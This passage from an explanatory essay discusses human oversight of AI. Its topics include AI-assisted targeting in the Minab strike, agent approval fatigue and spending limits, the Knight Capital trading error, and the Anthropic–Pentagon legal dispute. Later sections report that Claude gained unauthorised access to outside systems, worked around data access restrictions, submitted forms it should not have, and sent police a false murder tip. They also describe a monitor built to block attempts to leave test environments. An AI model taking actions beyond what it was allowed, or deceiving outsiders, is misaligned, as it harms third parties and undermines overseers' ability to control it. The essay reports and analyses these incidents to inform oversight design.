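- In September officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review described a series of preventable failures to Bloomberg. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, says these included relying too heavily on Palantir's system. Cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm also contributed, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).
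- Three sources told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings to check the old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab adds that the targeting platform itself contained such alerts.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The same article cites Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the site.

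People and AI could both have contributed, though Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI. Software can pass on an old record unchanged, and an officer may then trust the record more because it appears in a modern system next to hundreds of good ones. The accounts of what the reviewers knew are harder to reconcile. Semafor suggests that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason for doubt. The warnings that CNN describes would have given them a very good reason, unless those warnings never reached the people who approved the strike.

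In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. The comparison is a good reason not to treat Minab as a new kind of accident. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies current practice can speed up these errors.

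If Petraeus is right, someone had the strictest of the three kinds of control over the Minab strike, approval of the individual target. That person presumably had the power to stop the strike but didn't know, or didn't check, what the building was. A treaty limited to weapons that choose their own targets wouldn't have covered the strike, because Maven was decision support. Directive 3000.09 has the same limitation, since it mainly covers weapons rather than the software that suggests where to aim them.

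The Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November. Until it does, outsiders can't check how long the reviewers had, what Maven showed them about the age of the record, or whether they saw the warnings. The remedy depends on the answers. If the reviewers had too little time, the military needs more reviewers or fewer targets. If nobody could see the analyst's note, the military needs to connect its databases. If officers saw the warnings and carried on, it could have the software block a strike until someone has checked the site again.

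### Could machines spare civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A machine doesn't fear for its life or want revenge, so it can hold its fire until it is certain.

In one of the worst American mistakes, the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. The ship's computer had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A machine that acted only on its own data might not have fired.

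Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from a 2024 report cited by Air Force Times. In conditions such as bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30%. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. But even perfect recognition of buildings wouldn't have saved the school if the software had no current information about who was inside.

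Software might have saved the school in a different way, by searching public sources for schools near each target and stopping until someone had looked at the results. Such a check takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to trust a machine with the decision to fire. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

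More accurate targeting can still kill more civilians if it leads to more strikes. Suppose an air force hits 250 targets a day and 2% of them, or five, are mistakes. If new software halves the error rate but lets the same staff hit 1,000 targets a day, mistaken strikes rise to ten. Commanders could choose to use the software to hit the same 250 targets more carefully. In Iran, commanders chose to hit more targets, and by July the American commander reportedly said that the target list was mostly exhausted. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

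The argument from responsibility is that a person must decide because, in the words of one headline, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The philosopher Robert Sparrow developed a version of it in 2007. If a weapon chooses its own targets unpredictably, it seems unfair to blame the commander or the programmer for its choice, and punishing the weapon makes no sense.

Human decisions haven't produced much accountability either. The US military disciplined 16 people over the 2015 strike without charging any of them with a crime, and it punished nobody over the 2021 strike. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. But the law requires an attacker to do what is feasible to verify a target, and most of the evidence about whether that happened is in the unpublished review.

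Sparrow's argument is strongest against unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC would ban anyway. If the officer sends her drones over a crowded city by day, knowing their error rate, it is fair to hold her responsible for the result even though she didn't pick each vehicle. Responsibility therefore seems to depend more on whether she understands the weapon and sets sensible limits than on whether she approves every shot. A soldier can also refuse an unlawful order, which matters beyond the battlefield.

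### Escalation and nuclear weapons

A ship's crew may have well under a minute to stop an incoming missile, so speed is a good reason to automate some defences. But it is a poor reason to automate a decision that could start or widen a war. If a patrol drone returns fire after a stray shot, and the other side's drones respond, two governments could be fighting before either knows what happened. A commander who waits ten minutes may lose a drone, but she may also learn that the shot was an accident.

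The danger is greatest with nuclear weapons. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm because he doubted the new system and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov had independent reasons to doubt the system, which the reviewers of the Minab target may have lacked.

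In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification, and neither country gave up a weapon. It was also relatively easy to make, since few leaders want a computer to start a nuclear war. But it shows that rivals can agree on human control where both would suffer from an error. The talks in Geneva have not produced such an agreement for other weapons.

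The statement doesn't cover the software that informs the decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning can't inspect the satellites and would depend on what the system reports. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending that commitment to China and Russia would cover the kind of failure that Petrov caught.

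## How can people control systems that act faster than they can review?

Stanislav Petrov had to judge a single warning, but someone who supervises an AI agent may have to judge hundreds of actions an hour. An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. A bank's complaints agent, for example, might read customers' emails, look up their accounts, refund fees and send replies for hours at a time. The bank can reverse a mistaken refund, but it can't unsend an email that tells one customer about another's debts.

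One safeguard is to have the agent ask an employee before each action. If it acts every ten seconds, she gets 360 requests an hour. If one action in 1,000 would do harm, she sees a harmful one only about every three hours, so she will probably soon approve requests by habit, a problem called approval fatigue. The requests then slow the agent down without making it much safer, though the bank's records show that a person approved everything.

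### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Securities firms faced this problem first, because nobody can approve orders that a computer sends every few milliseconds. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital sent about four million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* attributes the error to a known coding defect, which left the firm's software unable to detect when it had filled an order.

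This went on for 45 minutes, at an average of nearly 1,500 orders a second, and left Knight with several billion dollars' worth of unwanted positions. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) puts its losses at more than $460 million. The Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that internal emails had given the firm a chance to fix the error, but they weren't alerts.

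An automatic limit could have prevented most of the damage. Suppose the unwanted positions grew evenly to $5 billion over the 45 minutes. A $100 million limit on those positions would have stopped trading after 54 seconds, probably before anyone had worked out what was wrong.

American law already required something like this. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the market access rule, in force since 2011, requires brokers to have controls against erroneous and duplicate orders, and against orders that exceed pre-set limits on total credit and capital. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2013), found that Knight's safeguards were inadequate and that the firm hadn't properly reviewed whether they worked. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, less than 3% of what the error had cost it. The risk of such a loss gave the firm a much stronger reason than the fine to install good limits,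 but it still didn't. This is a good argument for making firms test their controls as well as have them.

### Trading halts and stop functions

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they are connected to. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, considers this essential because an algorithm may not behave as expected, but firms don't need a single button that cancels everything.

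A stop function can't undo completed trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would have avoided 35 more minutes of orders but still owned the shares it had already bought. Someone also has to realise that a stop is needed.

Exchanges have their own controls, so the market doesn't depend entirely on each firm's. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to set out how they will manage volatility, suspend a firm's access and cancel transactions. One way to manage volatility is to halt trading. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index usually pauses all stock trading for 15 minutes, which gives people time to find out what is happening. But a halt that depends on prices won't help a firm whose software is losing money without moving the market.

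The European Commission's rules require a trading firm to have clear methods for testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. Someone chosen by senior management must also authorise its use. That person gives approval once, before the new or updated algorithm is used, and doesn't see the individual orders.

Limits are harder to set for AI agents than for trading software. Every trading order has a price and a quantity, so a limit in euros covers most of what can go wrong. The actions of the bank's agent have no common unit, and one email could do more damage than a thousand refunds.

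### Limits on an agent's actions

The bank can start by giving the agent narrow permissions. To answer a complaint, the agent needs to see the account of the customer who complained. If its login can't open other accounts, it can't reveal what is in them, even if its reasoning goes wrong. An instruction not to look at other accounts is weaker, because the agent may misunderstand or disregard it.

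Permissions don't prevent an agent from misusing the access it needs, such as the ability to send emails. They can also fail to prevent harmful combinations of permitted actions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives the example of two agents in one organisation. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to message a trading desk. If information from the documents reaches the desk, the organisation has a serious problem, even though each action was permitted.

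Human approval works better if the agent asks for it only before costly or irreversible steps. Suppose these make up 20 of every 1,000 actions, including the harmful one. The employee now gets about seven requests an hour, and one in 20 is harmful instead of one in 1,000. She has time to read each request and a much better reason to do so. But somebody has to decide in advance which steps need approval, and the list will have gaps. If the agent needs approval for refunds above €200, it can still make ten mistaken refunds of €190.

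A spending limit caps how much money an automated agent can lose before anyone reviews its actions. If a bank's agent can refund at most €1,000 a day, it can lose the bank no more than €3,000 in mistaken refunds over a three-day weekend. The limit should also apply to all the bank's agents together, because 500 agents with separate limits could refund €500,000 a day. Rate limits similarly restrict actions that spend no money, such as sending emails. An agent that can send only 20 emails an hour can't mislead thousands of customers in a morning. Neither kind of limit prevents a single action that spends little or no money but does serious harm.

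The bank also needs a way to stop the agent. Closing the program may not be enough, because the stop function also has to cancel queued actions, withdraw the agent's logins and stop any other agents the first one has given work to. Stopping can do harm if the agent has closed a customer's old account but hasn't yet opened the new one. The bank should therefore practise stopping the agent on test accounts and measure how long it takes. If a stop takes two minutes, an agent that acts every ten seconds will have taken another 12 actions.

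Software can sometimes stop an agent sooner than a person can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor the company built after its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When the monitor detects an attempt to leave that environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, who can then investigate without having to react in seconds. However, the monitor can stop only the behaviour it detects.

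### Finding out what an agent did

When these limits fail, the bank depends on its logs to find out. A typical entry might show that the agent sent a message at 18:02 and had permission to send it. Janssen argues that even a tamper-proof log of this kind can't settle many of the questions a court or regulator would ask.

He says a useful record must classify events in legally relevant terms, for example by marking a message as containing protected data. He says it must also record how events relate to each other, such as whether the message drew on a confidential document. To show that a person could have intervened, the record would need to include who had the authority to stop the message and how much time they had, since four seconds would hardly be enough.

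Janssen's argument is convincing for questions of this kind, since nobody can recover a fact that the record leaves out. But he presents these requirements as necessary, not sufficient. A detailed record can still be false or incomplete, and it doesn't help if nobody reads it. He has proposed an experiment in which expert panels would try to answer such questions from different kinds of records, but he hasn't yet reported results.

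Organisations can rarely review everything an automated system does, so they review samples. A random sample will usually reveal common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If one task in 10,000 includes a harmful action, a sample of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of containing one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 tasks. They can improve their odds by concentrating on riskier tasks, but they may then miss harm that nobody expected. Both methods find harm only after the system has acted.

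Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much material a review can involve. The company first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three incidents of unauthorised access. It later found a fourth in a set of records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records automatically and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, which turned up no further incidents of similar severity. A person who spent one minute on each flagged record would have needed about 85 working years.

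AI therefore has to do most of this reading, and a model may overlook the same things as the model it is checking. People can also dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer.

### Claude's actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local government agencies. For example, Claude had submitted a form it shouldn't have and had worked around data access restrictions. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact, and it considered them much less severe than the earlier security incidents. It informed the White House and the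 agencies involved.

In one case, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a police website and claimed to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. The department's system treated the tip as spam, so it never reached the homicide investigators.

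Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October, two days before it published its report. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They could not have known that a model had written the tip until Anthropic told them, which is one argument for outside supervision of developers.

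A spending or rate limit wouldn't have prevented the false tip, because Claude needed to submit only one free form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions protects only against what its writers thought of. If Anthropic had technically restricted the model to reading pages, it couldn't have sent the tip to the police. Requiring a person's approval before the model sent anything to an outsider would probably have worked too, if the person read the message.

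Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This should prevent similar incidents in those tests, but it may also make the tests less informative, since a model could behave differently on the open web. It also doesn't help a company whose agents need the web for their work.

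### Checking work beyond the reviewer's skill

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer may not know enough to judge what an agent has done. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people check an AI's answers on unfamiliar subjects. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants knew it was usually but not always right.

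In one experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed them with a language model and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done even better by always accepting the model's answer. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

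The researchers then tried to make checking easier. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got the model's suggestions about what to look up, and they were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest. After about 16 hours of research each, the freelancers were on average no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer unread.

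The research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong, and even in a group that earned a $15 bonus for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any claim in the answer as support for its conclusion. If only one of an answer's ten claims is false, someone who checks three at random has a 70% chance of missing it. The research still had some value, since people's confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

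Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73% accuracy. Two of them did better than all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result is another reason to have reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's when a mistake would be serious. This may not remove the bias completely, because a reviewer who can guess what the AI would say may still favour that answer.

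These experiments used older models, simple two-choice questions and people without the relevant training, so the exact figures probably don't apply to a bank's own experts. But better models could make the problem harder. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. They found that the people had probably helped because they knew things the model didn't. As models learn more, reviewers will have less of this knowledge to add.

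Reviewers can sometimes check the result without following the reasoning. An employee who doesn't understand how the bank's agent interpreted a complicated fee rule can still check whether it refunded the right customer and whether the refund matches the fee on the statement. She would find it harder to check whether the agent was right that the customer was legally owed nothing more.

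## Are AI firms becoming more powerful than states?

The Philadelphia police learned that an AI model had sent them a false murder tip only because Anthropic told them. Frontier AI firms, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, often know things about their systems that no public body knows. Some writers think these firms are becoming more powerful than states. If they are right, a law that requires human involvement in a decision may do less than it appears to, because governments would struggle to enforce it against the firms that run the systems.

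"More powerful" can mean several things, and a firm can be far ahead in one and far behind in another.

| Kind of power | What it allows | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Building data centres and hiring researchers | Spending per year |
| Political influence | Getting laws passed, weakened or delayed | Whether the outcome changes |
| Control of services | Withholding something a state relies on | How long the state can do without it, compared with how long a replacement takes |
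| Setting standards | Deciding what counts as safe in practice | Whose rule prevails when two conflict |
| Knowledge | Knowing first what the systems can do | Who learns of a danger first, and who chooses whom to tell |
| Lawful coercion | Taxing, searching, banning, imprisoning, using force | Who can compel whom |

A state can use coercion to gain some other kinds of power. It can tax a firm and demand its documents, and no firm can lawfully do the same to a state. But officials can only demand what they know to ask for, and a state that can't do without a firm's services will hesitate to punish it.

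### Money and political influence

Comparing a technology company's market value with a country's GDP doesn't show that the company is richer, though people often conclude this. Market value is the price investors put today on all the profits they expect the company to make, whereas GDP is the value of what a country produces in one year.

Comparing a company's market value with a country's GDP exaggerates the company's size. Suppose a company with a market value of $4 trillion pays its staff $50 billion in a year and makes $150 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. It adds about $200 billion to GDP that year, a twentieth of what a country with a GDP of $4 trillion produces. Comparing the company's sales with GDP would also exaggerate its size, because sales include whatever it paid its suppliers. Market value is better compared with the country's total wealth, which is usually several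 times its GDP.

Yearly spending is a fairer comparison. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, about a tenth of the more than $7 trillion the US federal government spends each year.

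But most of the government's money goes on pensions, health care, defence and interest, and American companies and investors put far more into AI than it does. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Companies and investors put in more than $109 billion in 2024. The ratio of 33 to one exaggerates the gap, because it leaves out military research and compares research with investment of every kind. But even ten times as much federal spending would have been less than a third of the private total.

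The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) gives an even larger figure, using Bloomberg's count of future spending by those four companies and Oracle. This isn't a yearly figure either, since it includes leases of up to 30 years. It is also partly a measure of weakness, because companies with such large commitments to landlords and suppliers have less freedom to change course. Alphabet and Meta were already spending more cash than they took in, and unlike governments, they can't raise taxes to cover the gap.

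Companies need only a tiny share of this money to influence politics. In The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, the Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda reports that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on one Democratic congressional primary in New York. The four companies plan to invest that much about every 20 minutes. The spending had no clear result, because AI firms and their executives backed different candidates and the winner had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda argues that it worked anyway, since every politician now knows the industry will spend millions against someone it dislikes. That is plausible, but one race is weak evidence. Better evidence would be legislators dropping bills they had supported before the industry spent the money.

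### Services, standards and knowledge

In 2021, the political scientist Ian Bremmer proposed that the world is "technopolar", meaning that a few technology companies shape it alongside states. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he later illustrated this thesis with the war in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in 2022, Elon Musk's company SpaceX sent satellite internet terminals within days and kept the country online. Months later, Ukraine asked Musk to extend the coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships, and he refused. Bremmer says even the Pentagon couldn't change Musk's mind.

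This is a good example of power over a service, because Ukraine needed the connection within hours and had no comparable supplier. It is a weaker example of firms overtaking states in general, because Ukraine was fighting for survival, and a richer country at peace could have arranged a second supplier in advance.

The same reasoning applies to automated decisions. Suppose a country's benefits agency uses a foreign firm's model to process claims, and replacing the model would take seven months. The firm could win major concessions by threatening to withdraw the model if claimants need their money every fortnight and the agency has dismissed the caseworkers who used to do the job. That threat would give the firm very little leverage if the agency could return to its old system in two days. Keeping some experienced caseworkers therefore protects the agency against pressure from its supplier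 as well as against the model's mistakes.

Segal thinks AI firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. He also expects firms to set technical and safety standards that pre-empt or limit government action. A firm's rules on acceptable use apply to its customers in every country as soon as it publishes them, while a parliament may need years to pass a law. Bremmer adds that rules for today's models would be out of date by the time they took effect. That is a serious problem for rules about particular techniques, but much less so for a rule requiring explanations for rejected applicants.

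The firms' lead over states is hardest to deny in knowledge. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, says that each firm, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The firms didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both firms plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

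The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. Although intelligence agencies have employed some of the world's best codebreakers for generations, two private companies learned of a danger to other people's bank accounts and medical records before the public authorities did, and they chose whom to tell.

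The firms told the US government first. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Britain's agency got its briefing from the United States. The disclosure therefore gave one state a head start over others, which is better evidence that AI firms can strengthen their home government than that they have escaped its control. But nothing in the announcement suggests that the firms had to tell anyone, so a government that relies on their goodwill may not get the next warning in time.

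### What states can still do to firms

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had issued subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give evidence, to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency was looking into possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for material on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

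The FTC needed no new law to open its investigation, because it already had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic said the investigation could be expensive and could change how it designs its models. Such an investigation can narrow the knowledge gap between regulators and firms by forcing firms to disclose information they would rather keep private. Some of the gap would remain, because investigators still have to understand what they receive, and consumer protection law covers only some of the dangers. The FTC has announced no findings so far.

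Governments can also control what firms sell abroad. Washington has banned exports of advanced chips to China, and the ban applies to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, however much money it loses. But the ban depends on enforcement. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told senators on 3 December that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips out. The Senate could make one of the world's most important executives answer questions in public without being able to keep the chips where the law requires.

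China's government controls its firms more tightly. Segal doubts that Chinese firms and the state always want the same things, but has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command.

The British East India Company is a clear historical example of a company with nearly all the powers of a state. Mukunda, in The Star, describes how it collected taxes, ran courts and commanded about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as Britain's own army. The company had ruled much of India for a century by the time Britain took over its lands and army after the Indian rebellion of 1857. Mukunda offers this as a warning about AI firms, though none of them has an army. The company's history also fits Segal's concern about weaker states. It had a royal charter and could never have conquered Britain, but Britain's greater power did not help people in Bengal.

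The answer depends largely on which state is meant. No AI firm can defy the United States or China for long on a matter their leaders really care about. A small country that buys all its AI from one American firm is in a much weaker position, especially if the US government supports the firm or orders it to stop supplying that country.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best recent test of a firm's power against its own government began as a contract dispute. In July 2025, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Claude's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

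The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law wasn't written for what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

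Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. He made the designation formal on 3 March. Because the department had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results.

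| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the measures were unlawful | 25 September: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |

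Judge Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. But she stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her final order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

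The Washington court gave the government much more latitude. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) notes that the ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work.

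Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the judges disagreed about the danger. Judge Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, or see what the military asks Claude to do. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two limits. The majority in Washington worried about how the company might design its models. The department tests each new model before using it, but tests can miss things, so that worry has some basis.

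The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and other suppliers. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in Washington in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". A customer who expects new demands has good reason to change suppliers but much less reason to suspect sabotage, because a company that secretly planned to disable its product would have little reason to argue openly about the contract.

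Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the Washington case, and the court had not announced a decision by mid-November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority used dictionary definitions of key terms even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

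### Who could bind whom

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. One piece of evidence supports him. Emil Michael, an under secretary, testified that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's usage limits. If an officer had to call during an attack, an unelected company executive would be making a military decision. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits. The department was also free to reject those limits and leave, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

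The department had planned to remove Claude by the end of August, but this took longer because the model was part of several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October and was working with OpenAI, Google and xAI instead. The replacement took about seven months, during which American forces used software containing Claude in the war with Iran. Anthropic would have had enormous leverage if it had been able to switch Claude off on 28 February. Even without that ability, it would have had a good deal of leverage if no rival had offered a comparable model.

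The government couldn't make Anthropic sign, but it could make refusing very expensive. The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic gave evidence that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least 20 times as much. An ordinary customer can only withdraw its own business, but the government also tried to take away other customers' business, and it took a court to stop it.

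The government was also divided. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration still divided in September. A firm that has lost one department as a customer may therefore keep its influence through another.

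The dispute did not settle whether a machine may choose whom to kill. Claude's terms of service prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, but that clause no longer applied once the department changed suppliers. OpenAI had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the department, which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing how the safeguards work. The other main limits are the laws of war and Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon interprets for itself. Relying on a supplier's contract or the buyer's own policy to keep a person in control of lethal force is worrying, because either can change without a public vote. Members of Congress had proposed several federal AI laws, but none had passed by early December.

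### When both grow stronger

Mukunda says power is zero-sum, so elected leaders have less of it if AI executives sit as their equals at a summit of world leaders. That may be true of influence at the summit, but a firm and its government can both gain power over other people, so a firm's gain isn't always its government's loss.

Bremmer revised his thesis in 2025 and now fears a "fusion" of state and corporate power more than a victory of either. He argued that states had fought back with export bans and industrial policy, and that companies with close ties to Washington, such as Microsoft and Palantir, were doing well. Advanced AI needs so much state support that several technology leaders had gone from trying to escape government to trying to capture it. His main example was Musk, who spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and then received sweeping authority over federal agencies.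 Bremmer sees the United States and China converging on systems that put control above consent, although firms have more influence in the United States and the party rules in China.

Musk's case has since become weaker evidence of capture. He left the government at the end of May 2025 and soon quarrelled publicly with the president, who could take back the authority he had lent. The treatment of Anthropic also looks more like a state disciplining a firm than like capture. But both episodes fit the broader idea of fusion fairly well. The Pentagon gave its business to companies that accepted its terms, and in return it got models without the two clauses it disliked.

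Comparing the power of the firm and the state in that arrangement leaves out much of what matters to the people their systems affect. If a government buys software to search citizens' messages for signs of disloyalty, the supplier gets a large contract and the government gets a capacity it lacked. Neither has a reason to tell a man that the software has flagged him, and if he never finds out, he can't ask for a person to review his case.

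## Does taking people out of decisions concentrate power?

A government that wants to search its citizens' messages for disloyalty has until now needed many people to read them and make arrests. Some of those people may refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. If software does the work and follows only its operator's instructions, the government no longer needs their cooperation. This is a reason to keep people involved in decisions even if the software never makes a mistake.

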